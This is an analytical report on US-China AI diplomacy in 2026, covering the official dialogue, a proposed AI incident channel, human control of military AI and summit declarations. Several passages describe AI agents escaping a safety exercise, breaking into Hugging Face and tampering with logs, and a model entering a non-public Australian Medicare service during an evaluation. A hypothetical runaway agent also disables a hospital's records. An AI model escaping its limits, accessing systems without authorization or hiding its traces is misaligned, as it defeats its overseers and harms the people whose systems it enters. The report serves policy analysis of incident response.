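In the Chinese account, reported by Global Times, Xi called for AI that "always remains under human control" and did not mention an agreement on military decisions. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI* shows that he had used nearly the same phrase at the White House in September, when he was talking about AI development and public well-being. The phrase could include weapons, but its use in Shenzhen is weak evidence of a new military commitment.

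Bessent may well have summarized a private conversation honestly. Xi could have agreed to a general remark that Bessent then put in his own words, or the two leaders could have been specific and left the details for later. After Lima, by contrast, Beijing itself published the sentence on nuclear weapons within a day, so no one had to rely on an American official's memory.

An early indication of the American position came from Geneva on 21 November, the day after the interview. Members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Washington had just passed up a chance to turn part of its political understanding with Xi into law, though it can consistently support that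 understanding and oppose a treaty.

### An officer with two minutes

In a hypothetical crisis, an officer is in charge of a coastal missile battery. An AI system tracking several hundred ships and aircraft predicts that one warship is about to attack and recommends sinking it. The officer sees a map, a confidence score of 93 per cent and a button to approve the strike. The officer has two minutes to decide and presses the button after 90 seconds.

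The missiles are conventional, so the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons does not apply. The other formulas give these answers:

| Formula | Does the officer's approval satisfy it? | Could the system have fired without the officer? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" (Bessent) | Yes, for the decision to fire | No |
| AI not autonomous for "major military actions" (Bessent) | Yes | Yes, if sinking one ship is not "major" |
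| AI "always remains under human control" (Xi) | Probably | Unclear |

The choice between "any" and "major" determines whether the officer needs to be there, but not whether the officer does anything useful. The system chose which ship to show, which sensor readings to discard and when to start the clock. If those choices also count as military decisions, the strike fails the stricter "any" formula, because no human took part in them. Bessent spoke of decisions that the AI "makes" and in which a human is "involved", which could still mean that the AI decides.

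Suppose also that the system has been right 19 times in a row. The officer has no second source to check and knows that a delay could get the battery's crew killed. Almost anyone would approve the twentieth recommendation. RSIS warns that people under pressure can rely too heavily on such recommendations, partly because they look more objective than a colleague's opinion. Liao raised a similar concern about commanders in wartime.

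Human involvement has failed to prevent a fatal error even with technology much simpler than today's AI. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had little time to check, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

The officer could be "involved" in the decision in different ways. In one arrangement, the system shows the raw radar picture, the officer can call the ship, and the missile launches only if the officer approves. In another, the missile launches automatically after two minutes unless the officer objects. If the officer freezes or loses the connection, the missile launches only under the second arrangement.

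A more useful agreement would specify what the officer must be able to see, how long the officer has, and what happens if the officer does not answer. For at least some kinds of weapon, the two governments could discuss those details without revealing the software. Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. A modest first step would be to work through a few with Chinese officers.

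## The official dialogue set up in 2026

Economic officials lead the forum in which the two governments now discuss AI. Trump and Xi agreed to start it in Beijing in May 2026. Teams under Bessent and He Lifeng held the first session in New York on 20 September, and the White House named it the SI Dialogue five days later. Both governments then promised another exchange by the end of November. As of early December, it is unclear whether it took place.

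### Why Washington came back to the talks

In its first year, the second Trump administration showed little interest in discussing AI safety with Beijing. Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, seems to have changed that quickly. According to a Fudan University preview of the Beijing summit, The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue under Bessent.

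Washington could take some comfort that an American company had built Mythos first and kept it private, but a rival would probably match it eventually. If the rival's model was open, a criminal gang could use it to attack a hospital or a bank in either country. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a shared worry of both governments. Trump's June order on testing frontier models, mainly for cyber capabilities, suggests that the American alarm was more than a talking point for the summit.

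Beijing had a further reason to worry, because Anthropic had left Chinese organisations out of its early-access scheme for Mythos. It may have seen talks with Washington as a way to learn more about the danger, but this is an inference. When China's Foreign Ministry announced the talks, its spokesman spoke of governance and the common welfare and did not mention Mythos or cyberattacks.

Mythos is also only part of the explanation. Xi had asked for more official contact on AI in Busan in October 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of the model. In Beijing the two presidents also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, so they were already creating new forums, and a promise to talk about AI was easy to add. AI probably joined the agenda that spring because of Mythos, and the Treasury got the job because of the trade negotiations.

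### Beijing in May and the wait that followed

Beijing formally announced the dialogue on 19 May, four days after Trump returned home. Guo Jiakun, answering a reporter's question at a daily press briefing, said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. He added that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance.

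American officials confirmed the plan less formally. According to aisafetychina, Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. Protocols are procedures for dealing with something specific, while Guo's wording was much looser and named no danger. The governments had differed in the same way after Woodside, when only the White House said that the talks would address risk.

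Four months passed without a formal meeting. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two sides planned to talk before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September but had not fixed a date. On 4 September, Laurie Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) cited two people briefed on the plans and reported that the two sides were preparing to meet in the middle of the month. These would be the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

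Beijing would not confirm even that much. When a reporter asked on 7 September about talks in the coming weeks, Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied only that the two sides were in communication on AI, as Shao and Feng (2026) reported for Xinhua. The meeting took place 13 days later. Her answer may have been ordinary diplomatic caution, but it left American officials and unnamed sources to supply nearly everything known in advance about the first session.

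### New York and Washington in September

The day after the New York session, Bessent told CNBC that he and He Lifeng had agreed to set up a formal dialogue, including an "incident line". Bessent said they would then start on protocols so that both sides could agree on "what the leading AI dangers are". He gave uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers as examples, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

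The Chinese accounts give much less detail. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, and presented them as part of consultations on trade. Four days after the session, the Commerce Ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, summarized the results of the eighth round of those consultations. He listed tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, and said the two sides had reached consensus on several points. On AI, he said only that they had held their first dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention an incident line or any particular danger.

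A likely reason for the difference is that the negotiators had not got very far. In *What will China and the US discuss in the November AI dialogue*, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very tight and that the two countries would take up specific issues in November. Bessent's version is compatible with this, since he also spoke of protocols as still to come.

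Trump and Xi approached AI differently at their summit later that week. Beforehand, Trump wrote on social media that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes both remarks. Xi's remark does not rule out leaving things as they are, but it does little to confirm Trump's account of China's position.

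The White House published the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage on AI, quoted in the Korea Times, the two countries had established the SI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and would set up a channel for incidents. Xinhua gave almost the same account the next day, so the governments plainly had an agreed text, or something close to one, on the basic points.

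The two accounts differ slightly. Xinhua said the next round would be "in" November. The White House reported that the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Xinhua left out. More importantly, both accounts describe an exchange of views, which does not commit either government to agree on anything, let alone to change how it tests or regulates models.

According to CBS News, Trump told reporters on 26 September that the Chinese "want to stop our progress" because the United States was ahead by at least a year, and perhaps a year and a half. Sullivan attributed a similar suspicion to Beijing, so each side may suspect that the other has come to the talks to slow it down.

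Beijing kept its public support for the dialogue general. On 28 September it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The reporter had assumed that the New York session was not a meeting of the dialogue, and Mao did not correct this, although the Commerce Ministry had already called that session the dialogue's first.

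### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would take the dialogue forward, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported. By then the two teams had begun to discuss the agenda and the participants, in person and online, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

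The closest Chinese counterpart to the speech is the list of topics that Yuyuan Tantian had published on 2 October. The first was how to classify AI risks. The two sides would have to settle what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. The other topics were rules for reporting incidents and a wider framework that would give more countries a say. The list was commentary informed by conversations with people close to the talks, and it does not bind the Chinese government.

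Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, which Global Times took from Xinhua, mentions AI in one sentence, where Xi asks for closer coordination on safety risks as well as human control. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the US-China relationship as a whole, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The White House had not released its own readout when that article appeared.

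The American account therefore comes mainly from what Trump and Bessent said back in Washington on 20 November. Bessent described the understanding on military decisions. Trump told a press conference that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. At the Asia-Pacific summit a day or two earlier, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. These positions are consistent if Trump accepts a private arrangement with Xi but no international rules.

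The content of the arrangement is less clear. Trump has spoken of "minimal" guardrails and said that the leaders "didn't get into definitions". Suppose a Chinese company wanted to let anyone download a model as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. Some people would say that a guardrail should at least prevent this, but that would mean restricting how Chinese companies release their models, which Beijing has given no sign of accepting. Without a definition of the guardrails, neither the company nor its regulator could tell whether they allow the release.

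### Whether officials met in November

In September Bessent said senior officials would meet again on AI in Shenzhen in about two months. The Korea Times wrote that the "next exchange" in the fact sheet probably meant the presidents' own meeting there. If so, the two governments kept their promise on 19 November, because Xi raised AI and both Americans described agreements on it when they returned.

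The first exchange had been a session between teams of officials, and Xinhua had promised a "next round". Two days after the presidents met, UDN still expected a session, which it said the two sides had formally confirmed for 27 November. It named no official as the source of the date, and no other outlet seems to have reported it. The date was also the day after Thanksgiving, when much of official Washington is on holiday. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin also gave November for the next dialogue, without a day, in a photo caption accompanying a commentary by Gilad Abiri.

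The farm talks are a useful comparison because they belong to the same trade consultations. A new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. China's Commerce Ministry issued a statement the next day, although the group had announced no specific agreements, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels* reports that the ministry had also confirmed a video meeting of the trade council within a week. The ministry did not mention an AI session at the time.

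No announcement from either government of an AI session led by a vice premier has come to light. A ministry that publicises a routine meeting on farm trade would probably have announced one. The session may have been postponed, or more junior officials may have met quietly. The only confirmed session of officials so far is the one in New York.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News early in the month that Xi was coming, according to the Russian newspaper AiF. The known agenda is trade. The presidents still have to complete the tariff cuts and decide what happens to the truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Sky News Arabia also lists a dispute over Chinese rare earth supplies. Neither government appears to have published plans for the presidents or their officials to discuss AI in Miami.

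### The case for and against a trade channel

The Geneva channel ended because nobody was obliged to arrange a second round. Putting AI inside the trade talks solved this problem, since Bessent and He Lifeng were going to meet anyway to maintain the tariff truce. Both also have direct access to their presidents, and He Lifeng outranks the ministries that would have to carry out a decision. A dialogue between technical agencies would have had to build this authority from nothing.

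One drawback appeared at the first session, when time ran short. Another is that negotiators who want results will tend to choose easier subjects. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, suggested that the two sides might begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, which could build trust. He counted AI among the contentious issues. His approach may be good for the relationship as a whole, but it could delay talks on AI until after those on farm trade.

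The published aims of the dialogue do not include export controls on chips, which the Chinese had raised in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander recommended leaving them out, along with policy on open models and access to American ones, so that the two sides could stick to technical risks they share. But the AI talks are not fully separate from trade disputes, because the officials who would need to protect the talks from those disputes also handle them. He Lifeng complained to Bessent about American trade restrictions in a video call in July, and in November Beijing threatened countermeasures over a new chip rule.

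Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening its chip controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, warned in the same article that technical dialogue will become harder if Americans publicly attribute Chinese progress to theft and loopholes.

Mallaby's bargain seems premature. Washington would give up chips, which are easy to count, in return for a promise about risks the two governments have yet to define. Bessent also said after Shenzhen that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on which chips China may buy, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Triolo's warning is harder to dismiss because it applies even if nobody mentions chips in the AI sessions. Chinese officials will still know about the controls when Americans ask how they test their models.

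Neither government mentioned companies in its account of the New York session. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, attended the Beijing and Washington summits, but that does not mean he took part in the AI talks. There are good reasons to leave companies out, since a developer might lobby for its own products and officials may be less willing to discuss a cyberattack in front of a business that sells to both countries.

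Developers know the most about how their models behave and how to test them. Bessent has said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to". If he is right, the two governments could agree on a protocol and then find that it depends on steps only the laboratories can take. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, so Washington would need to persuade the companies before it could promise Beijing much. The officials could at least consult the companies at home before each session.

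The Treasury also needs help from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Shortly before Shenzhen, Bessent complained publicly that Commerce was taking too long to restrict exports of some Nvidia chips, according to Head Topics. He later played down the disagreement. The dispute may not affect the testers, but it is an awkward start for a dialogue that relies on the Treasury's authority and Commerce's expertise.

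The trade channel was probably the quickest way to start a dialogue, and it may keep it going, but it has not yet provided technical expertise. The trade council offers a simple model for adding that expertise, because its working group on agriculture met ten days after the council did. Neither government has announced a similar group of specialists for AI.

### What stands behind each aim

The two governments and their officials have named at least seven aims for the dialogue or related cooperation. Some have much more support than others.

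| Aim | Who has stated it | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange views on risks and benefits | Both governments | Matching texts from September, two named leaders and a promised exchange by or in November |
| Set up an incident channel | Both governments | Matching texts from September; no published start date or named operator |
| Agree on the leading dangers | Bessent; Chinese state-linked commentary | An interview and an article |
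| Exchange practices for testing models before release | Bessent | His speech of 10 November; no date or named testers |
| Keep AI under human control | Xi and Bessent | Separate remarks with similar wording |
| Create joint guardrails | Trump | Remarks to the press; no definitions |
| Give more countries a say in governing AI | China's Foreign Ministry; Chinese state-linked commentary | Chinese statements only |

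The two sides seem closest on the third aim. Bessent wants to agree on what the main dangers are, and Yuyuan Tantian wants to decide what counts as a major risk. Both mention AI that its operators can no longer control. If specialists from the two countries met, this would be a sensible place to begin. They could compare how serious they consider a few real cases, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

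The exchange on testing matters more for the safety of models, but has less support. Bessent said only that he expected it, and it is missing from the White House's and Xinhua's descriptions of the dialogue and from Yuyuan Tantian's list. "Best practices" could also cover very different things. American and Chinese testers might simply tell each other how they stop a model from recognising that it is in a test, which would not require either side to hand over a model or reveal a dangerous result. A more ambitious exchange would have each country test the other's unreleased models, but Trump has more or less ruled that out by saying that he is "not looking to open it up".

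Even the modest version needs people to carry it out. CAISI is the obvious choice on the American side, while China would have to pick from several institutions. The two governments would also have to decide how much their testers may say. Abiri has proposed that the talks also cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from methods to obligations, which would be much harder for Washington because testing in the United States is still voluntary.

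## The channel for reporting AI incidents

The incident channel is the most practical step the two governments have agreed to on AI, because an outsider could in principle check whether it works. As of early December 2026, there is no record of either government using it. Neither has announced that the channel is open, named an office to run it or defined what counts as an incident.

### From proposal to agreement

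Bessent proposed the channel to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wanted each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, not a treaty. He called it a "notification mechanism" (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). Beijing did not say at the time whether it accepted, and Xinhua left the proposal out of its summary of the talks.

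Five days later both governments announced the agreement. In its only sentence on the channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It left out Bessent's reference to national security. It also did not explain what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The agreement could therefore cover either much more or less than Bessent had proposed.

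In November Bessent said that each government would be able to warn the other quickly if "its" models were involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes. If he meant this literally, each side would report only on its own country's models. Washington would not have to warn Beijing about a criminal gang using a modified Chinese model, though Beijing might want to know. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit a week later, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), does not mention the channel.

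### What a useful warning requires

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that both sides would probably want to report incidents such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This could happen, for instance, if an agent that a Californian company was testing got out onto the internet and cut off a hospital in Chengdu from its patient records.

The company first has to notice the incident. The hospital knows only that its computers have failed. The company may see some odd traffic, unless the agent has tampered with the logs, as the agents at Hugging Face did. For some hours, the hospital and the company may each know only part of what happened.

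The next step is for the company to tell Washington, but nothing published about the channel requires it to. Paul Triolo of DGA Group told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules are poorly suited to this. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The reports go to a state emergency office, not to the federal government. Since November 2025, Chinese regulators have required the operator of an affected network to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. In this example the operator is the hospital, so Beijing could learn of the damage well before Washington learned of the cause.

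*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes private companies as a key element missing from the plan. OpenAI has publicly asked for "secure channels of communication" about threats and vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). This request is encouraging, but reporting its own accident the same night is harder for a company than endorsing such channels in general.

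Next, an official has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing. Triolo suggests reporting when an AI agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, a much higher threshold. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says both leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries still have no shared criteria for when to give notice, according to EconoTimes.

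The hospital accident would meet both Triolo's and Chan's tests, but officials in Washington may know only that an agent is out of control, and not yet that a hospital is involved. If they must wait for evidence of harm, the warning will come too late to prevent it. Triolo's test allows an earlier warning but would also lead to more messages about agents that turn out to have done little or no harm.

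Some office also has to send the warnings, and neither government has said who would receive them. Triolo thinks the job would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. CAISI would be a natural choice on the American side. The Treasury leads the dialogue, but it is unlikely to have staff who can analyse a runaway agent at any hour. In Beijing, the Cyberspace Administration has authority over networks and the Foreign Ministry has the diplomatic contacts.

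They have not published a format for the message either. The closest thing to a proposal is a dedicated military hotline for AI, which Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has suggested, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* explains that officials could use it to clarify whether an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The Chengdu hospital would need a message that also gave the time the agent got out, the internet addresses it was using and a way to block it.

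Beijing must then believe the message, which may be the hardest part, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Details that the Chinese can check are therefore worth more than assurances. The American account becomes more credible if the hospital's engineers find the same addresses in their own records and the intrusion stops when the Americans say they have shut the agent down. This still wouldn't prove that the attack was an accident, since a deliberate attacker could also stop on time.

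Finally, both sides have to act. The company has to shut down the agent, the hospital has to block it, and Beijing has to hold off from retaliating while it investigates. The two governments have not announced any duty to reply to a message or even acknowledge it. Without an acknowledgement, Washington could not tell whether its warning had reached someone with authority or would go unread until the office opened.

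### Earlier crisis lines

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, and opened them in 1988. Staff work around the clock and exchange written messages in formats agreed in advance. Most of the messages are routine notices under arms-control agreements, such as the planned date and launch area of a missile test. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The duty officer who receives a notification does not have to work out what it means or whether the sender had permission to send it.

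In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers for cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia about interference in the US presidential election. The message arrived, but it is hard to tell whether the warning changed Russia's behavior.

Constant routine use probably did the most to keep this line reliable, but that use came from treaties that specified exactly what each side had to report. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it stopped sending the notices that treaty required, though it promised to keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The US-China channel has no such list of reportable events, so its staff could wait years for a first message.

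The US-China Defense Telephone Link is a more discouraging precedent. The two defense ministries set it up in 2008 so that senior officials could speak directly, and in 2015 they agreed on a procedure for using it in a military crisis. In February 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart over the link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel, a former US diplomat, in the newsletter ChinaTalk. China's defense ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

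The obstacle was apparently political rather than technical. Beijing did not want to hold a call between defense ministers just after the Americans had shot down its balloon. Something similar may have happened in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Lim and Kok note that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. That case closely resembles an AI accident, because one side urgently needed to explain a mistake that the other had good reason to see as an attack.

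Regular naval talks have lasted better. Beijing suspended several channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan. Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume maritime safety talks, according to Axios' *Biden and China's Xi agree to resume military-to-military communications* (2023). UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the two militaries have met twice a year since April 2024, most recently in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit. Routine contact did not protect these talks from a dispute over Taiwan, but it gave both sides familiar meetings to return to.

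In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They have not explained how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel. If a military drone's software failed near Taiwan, for example, an officer would need to know which channel to use.

A duty desk would be a better model for AI than a direct line to a minister. Junior staff could answer a message about a runaway AI agent without appearing to make a political concession. They would still need instructions, agreed beforehand, that let them reply even when relations were bad.

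### Two break-ins

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, two months before the channel existed even on paper. The agents had escaped from a safety exercise that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI and Hugging Face were best placed to know about the break-in first. It was public by 23 July, when a Politico article, linked in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), connected the hack with a House bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI.

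Chinese officials probably learned about the break-in from the news. An open Chinese model helped to contain the agents, but its developer would not necessarily have known it was being used. Beijing had a legitimate interest in an early warning, because Chinese developers distribute many of their models through Hugging Face and would have wanted to know whether the intruders had altered any files. Washington could have told Beijing what it knew without revealing anything about how OpenAI's agents worked. The incident would have suited the channel well, although reporting it would have been embarrassing.

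The Australian incident happened a month earlier, in June, but took much longer to become known. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

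Australia is a close American ally, so mistrust between the two governments does not plausibly explain a three-month delay. The dates alone do not show whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to tell anyone. But if the company caused the delay, even a perfect channel between the US and Australian governments would have had nothing to pass on until September. A channel between the US and China will likewise be only as fast as the companies that supply the information.

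The new channel would not cover Australia. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. So Washington seems unlikely to open the channel to many other countries, though it could set up similar channels with its allies.

### A discovery that Washington may want to keep

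On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect post-quantum standards, which are newer and designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards. They had told the US government first and did not publicly name the affected algorithms. Washington briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

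There is no public sign that Washington warned China, and Global Times covered the announcement without mentioning a warning. This is weak evidence that Washington gave none, since the announcement is very recent and a private message might never become public.

Washington would have reasons to withhold a warning. Naming the algorithms would help Chinese banks protect themselves, but it would also help Chinese codebreakers attack American networks, which have not finished moving to the newer standards. American intelligence agencies may also want to read Chinese messages that the weak algorithms protect. The US government already has a formal process for a similar choice, whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence use. Britain's case is different because it is an ally that already shares a great deal of secret intelligence with the United States.

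There is also a case for telling Beijing about the weaknesses, since a criminal gang that found them could rob a bank in either country and the damage could spread through the financial system. Washington could have urged Beijing to adopt post-quantum standards sooner without naming an algorithm. This would have had few drawbacks, but it would have added little to what the companies have now told everyone.

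The Chinese state newspaper Global Times argues that if only a few foreign models can find and repair such security flaws, other countries in effect decide when China can defend itself. It says many Chinese companies have only limited access to those models, and that asking them security questions can lead to account suspensions. The incident channel would not solve this problem unless the two governments agreed that it covers dangerous discoveries as well as accidents.

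The three cases come out differently under the triggers that officials and experts have suggested. The entries below are judgments from the public facts.

| Suggested trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security event (Bessent, September) | Arguable | Probably not for the US or China | Yes |
| Serious incident involving the sender's own models (Bessent, November) | Yes | Arguable | Unclear; the models made a discovery and did not malfunction |
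| Agent gains unauthorized access in either country (Triolo) | Yes | No; the portal was in Australia | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | No | Not so far |

No trigger clearly covers all three. The cryptographic weaknesses could affect the most people, but they clearly meet only one of the four tests. The two governments may reasonably start with accidents, but they should at least agree on whether a discovery of this kind belongs in the channel.

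### The case against the channel

The channel could spread false alarms. CNN reported in September that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to write an intelligence report that spring. According to Biddle's retelling, the report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The information was false, but the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. If officials rely on similar tools to detect AI incidents, they could send Beijing a mistaken warning or act on one they receive.

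Senders could mark early messages as unconfirmed and correct them later. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed incident categories, contact points and emergency procedures would help both sides clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. The case of the ship also shows the danger of not asking. Washington could have contacted Beijing before preparing to use force, though a Chinese denial would have resolved little and asking would have revealed that Americans were tracking the ship.

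The second objection is that warnings give away secrets. A detailed message could reveal how the sender detected an incident or what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan suggests that they begin with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. This should work for most accidents. The hospital in Chengdu, for example, needs to know how to block the agent, not how the company trained it. It works badly for the cryptographic weaknesses, because a useful warning about them has to include the secret.

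The most serious objection is that nobody will answer in a crisis. Kimmel warns that the unanswered balloon call of 2023 could foreshadow an AI hotline that goes unused. Manoj Harjani of RSIS thinks the notification mechanism is easily achievable as a confidence-building measure, but he too questions whether the two sides would use it effectively. Sun replies that the channel does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. Sun is probably right that the two countries can set it up without trusting each other. But the balloon call did not fail for lack of a contact point or an agreed procedure, so his proposals alone would not prevent a repeat.

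Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. A weekly test message would be a simple way to start. It would reveal no secrets, and a missed reply would expose a problem while there was still time to fix it. The two governments could also exchange notes on already public incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, to practise the format and find out where their thresholds differ. Neither government has announced plans for a test.

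## Declarations at summits and the United Nations

The United States and China also meet in larger forums, mainly the United Nations General Assembly and a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. Both governments have endorsed several of the same nonbinding texts there. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is still the only summit text about the dangers of frontier models that both have endorsed. At the later summits, either one of the two did not endorse the text or the text hardly mentioned those dangers.

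| Date | Text | United States | China | What supporters agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Study frontier risks together; develop policies at home |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Led | Co-sponsored | Encourage testing before release; help poorer countries |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Connect their AI safety institutes |
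| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Identify thresholds for severe risk |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | Supported | Led | Help developing countries build and use AI |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Widen access; make AI sustainable |
| August 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a dialogue | Let it pass without a vote | Supported | Set up both bodies |
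| November 2025 | APEC AI Initiative | Endorsed | Endorsed | Promote innovation, skills and investment |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN panel's members | Voted against | Voted for | Start the panel's work |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Take note of voluntary projects |

### What both accepted at Bletchley Park

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned problems with controlling these models. Bessent named almost the same risks three years later.

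The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks. Each would also develop its own policies, including tools for safety testing and more expertise in the public sector. But they would collaborate only "as appropriate", and their approaches could differ with national circumstances and laws, so a government could do very little and still claim to have kept its word.

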